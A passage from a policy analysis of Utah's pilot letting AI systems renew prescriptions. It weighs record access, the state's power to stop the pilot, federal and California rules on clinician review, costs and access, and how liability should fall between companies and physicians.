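Even a high pass mark is a poor measure of danger. Legion could disagree with its physicians in four of 250 cases and still pass, whether those four concerned a missing date or a suicidal patient. Nolla's agreement is better here because it also requires the AI to miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that rule out treatment by the AI. But if only 20 of several hundred patients have such a condition and the AI catches all 20, it could still miss as many as one in seven in the long run. The company could add simulated patients with these conditions to get a better estimate.

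### Should the system have to see the patient's record?

Surescripts can show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. It can't reliably show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a specialist told her last month to stop taking the drug. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the state considered whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's electronic health record. It set out three options:

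- Option A would require either the record or a free telehealth appointment before the AI could renew anything.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of the two on the first or second visit. Patients could decline both, and Doctronic would record why.
- Option C would change nothing.

The office recommended Option B. Its best argument is that other prescribers also often work without the full record. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and covering physicians in ordinary practices approve queues of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill of most ongoing medicines without a prescriber's approval. The office also worried that Option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

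The office also gives the main objection to its own comparison. An emergency doctor without the record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's AI has neither advantage. Old test results and recent changes matter most in long-term illness.

Three of the office's reasons look weak. People without a regular doctor could still use the service under Option A by taking the free appointment, so far fewer than 22.1% would be shut out. The office also relies on a physician reviewing every renewal in phase 1, but that reason no longer applies in phase 2, when missing information becomes more dangerous. And it says no drug on the list needs routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposes blood tests for patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban (another blood thinner) and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

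Those proposals for riskier drugs are arguably the most useful part. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about black stools, unusual bruising, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would get only 30 days' supply at first and see a physician after about 90 days. A physician would then review the case twice a year. For the woman on apixaban, a required question about black stools would probably protect her better than a physician glancing at the AI's summary.

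The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Its current FAQ lists both flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, as removed. For the remaining drugs, a sensible rule would be to drop prior clinician approval only when the AI has the necessary recent test results, and to keep it when the patient has declined to share her record.

### Who can stop it?

The office can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. Utah's medical board has only an advisory role, so it can't end the agreement itself. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it heard of the agreement only after it was made. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, says he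 and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a fair answer for phase 1, but the board's main worry was that the AI would renew prescriptions without clinical oversight. For phases 2 and 3, the state has in effect promised to look at the data first. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

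The power to stop a pilot is of little use if nobody learns of the harm. About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is mildly reassuring, but Doctronic only has to report harms it knows about. If the woman on apixaban goes to an emergency department with a bleeding ulcer, the doctors there may never learn that an AI renewed her tablets. The state could look for such cases by checking hospital admissions for the pilot's patients, which would work much better than waiting for complaints.

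Utah requires companies running pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's, to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report triggers a return to full physician review. This is a good rule, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to new treatments.

### Laws that depend on review

US federal law also treats software differently if a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on the exemption, and it now generally tolerates software that gives a single recommendation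 when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

The test is whether the clinician could check the advice, even if she never does. This is understandable, since a regulator can inspect software more easily than it can monitor how carefully a doctor reviews its advice. But software can pass the test by listing its reasons, even when the clinician has no time to work through them.

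Doctronic's AI seems unlikely to qualify after phase 1, when no clinician sees the recommendation before it takes effect. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told the Inquirer's reporter that the FDA should be involved, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked it for permission. The FDA said it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots, and it has signalled that it will mostly leave them alone.

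Since January 2025, California has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to say so and explain how to reach a human. A clinic can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, which gives clinics a reason to have drafts reviewed. However, for each faulty draft in Biro's simulation, most physicians who read it failed to correct it. California's rule would have allowed the wrong advice to reach their patients without any warning that an AI had written it. A disclaimer on every AI-drafted message would provide that warning, though patients might soon ignore it.

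AI scribe suppliers on England's NHS registry certify themselves, so the clinician who signs the note has to do much of the checking.

### Is faster access worth the risk?

The best argument for dropping approval is that delay also harms patients. A patient who runs out of apixaban is at risk of a stroke. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Researchers have linked missed medication to roughly 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and an AI that renews a prescription at midnight for $4 could prevent some of these deaths.

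It's unclear how many, though. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a renewal doesn't help them. A patient who has run out may also be able to get an emergency refill from a pharmacist. The state has no robust evidence of benefit yet because it planned to measure most outcomes in the later phases. It may therefore have to decide whether to drop approval before it knows how much the service helps patients.

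Requiring physician approval costs money. If a physician needed three minutes per request, they could review 20 an hour. At $4 each, those requests would bring in $80, which is less than most US physicians earn per hour and leaves nothing for the software. A higher fee could pay for approval and would still be well below the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit, but it would deter some of the patients the pilot is supposed to help.

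Many doctors think renewals are less routine than they look. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that an illness is getting worse. Smith says he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. Some doctors let prescriptions expire so that patients come in for a check-up, and Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that AI renewals could remove that contact. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have an interest here, but that doesn't make either side wrong about blood thinners.

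The pilot limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before she must see a clinician. These visits preserve some of the contact between patient and clinician, and are probably a better use of a physician's time than approving each renewal from a summary.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Every renewal in the Utah pilot carries a licensed physician's name. In phase 1, that makes sense because a physician has approved the renewal. In later phases, the physician may have agreed only to the protocol the AI follows and never seen the patient's request.

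The state has promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The promise protects her licence but doesn't stop an injured patient from suing her or the company.

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

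Companies have a reason to keep requiring a clinician's signature even if review catches few errors, because patients can then blame the clinician instead of the company. This is unfair when the clinician had no realistic chance of catching the mistake. It is also bad for safety, because a company that expects the reviewer to take the blame has less reason to fix its software. A reviewer who approves hundreds of summaries a day can't make up for a question the software left out.

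But releasing clinicians from all responsibility would also be a mistake, since some would stop reading. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. If the AI never asked the woman on apixaban about bleeding, the company should be responsible for the result. If she reported black stools and the physician approved the renewal even though the AI had put them at the top of its summary, the physician should be responsible. If the black stools appeared only on the fourth page of a transcript that the company gave the physician 20 seconds to review, most of the blame belongs to the company. A court could tell these cases apart only if the log contained the AI's questions, the patient's answers and what was on the physician's screen.
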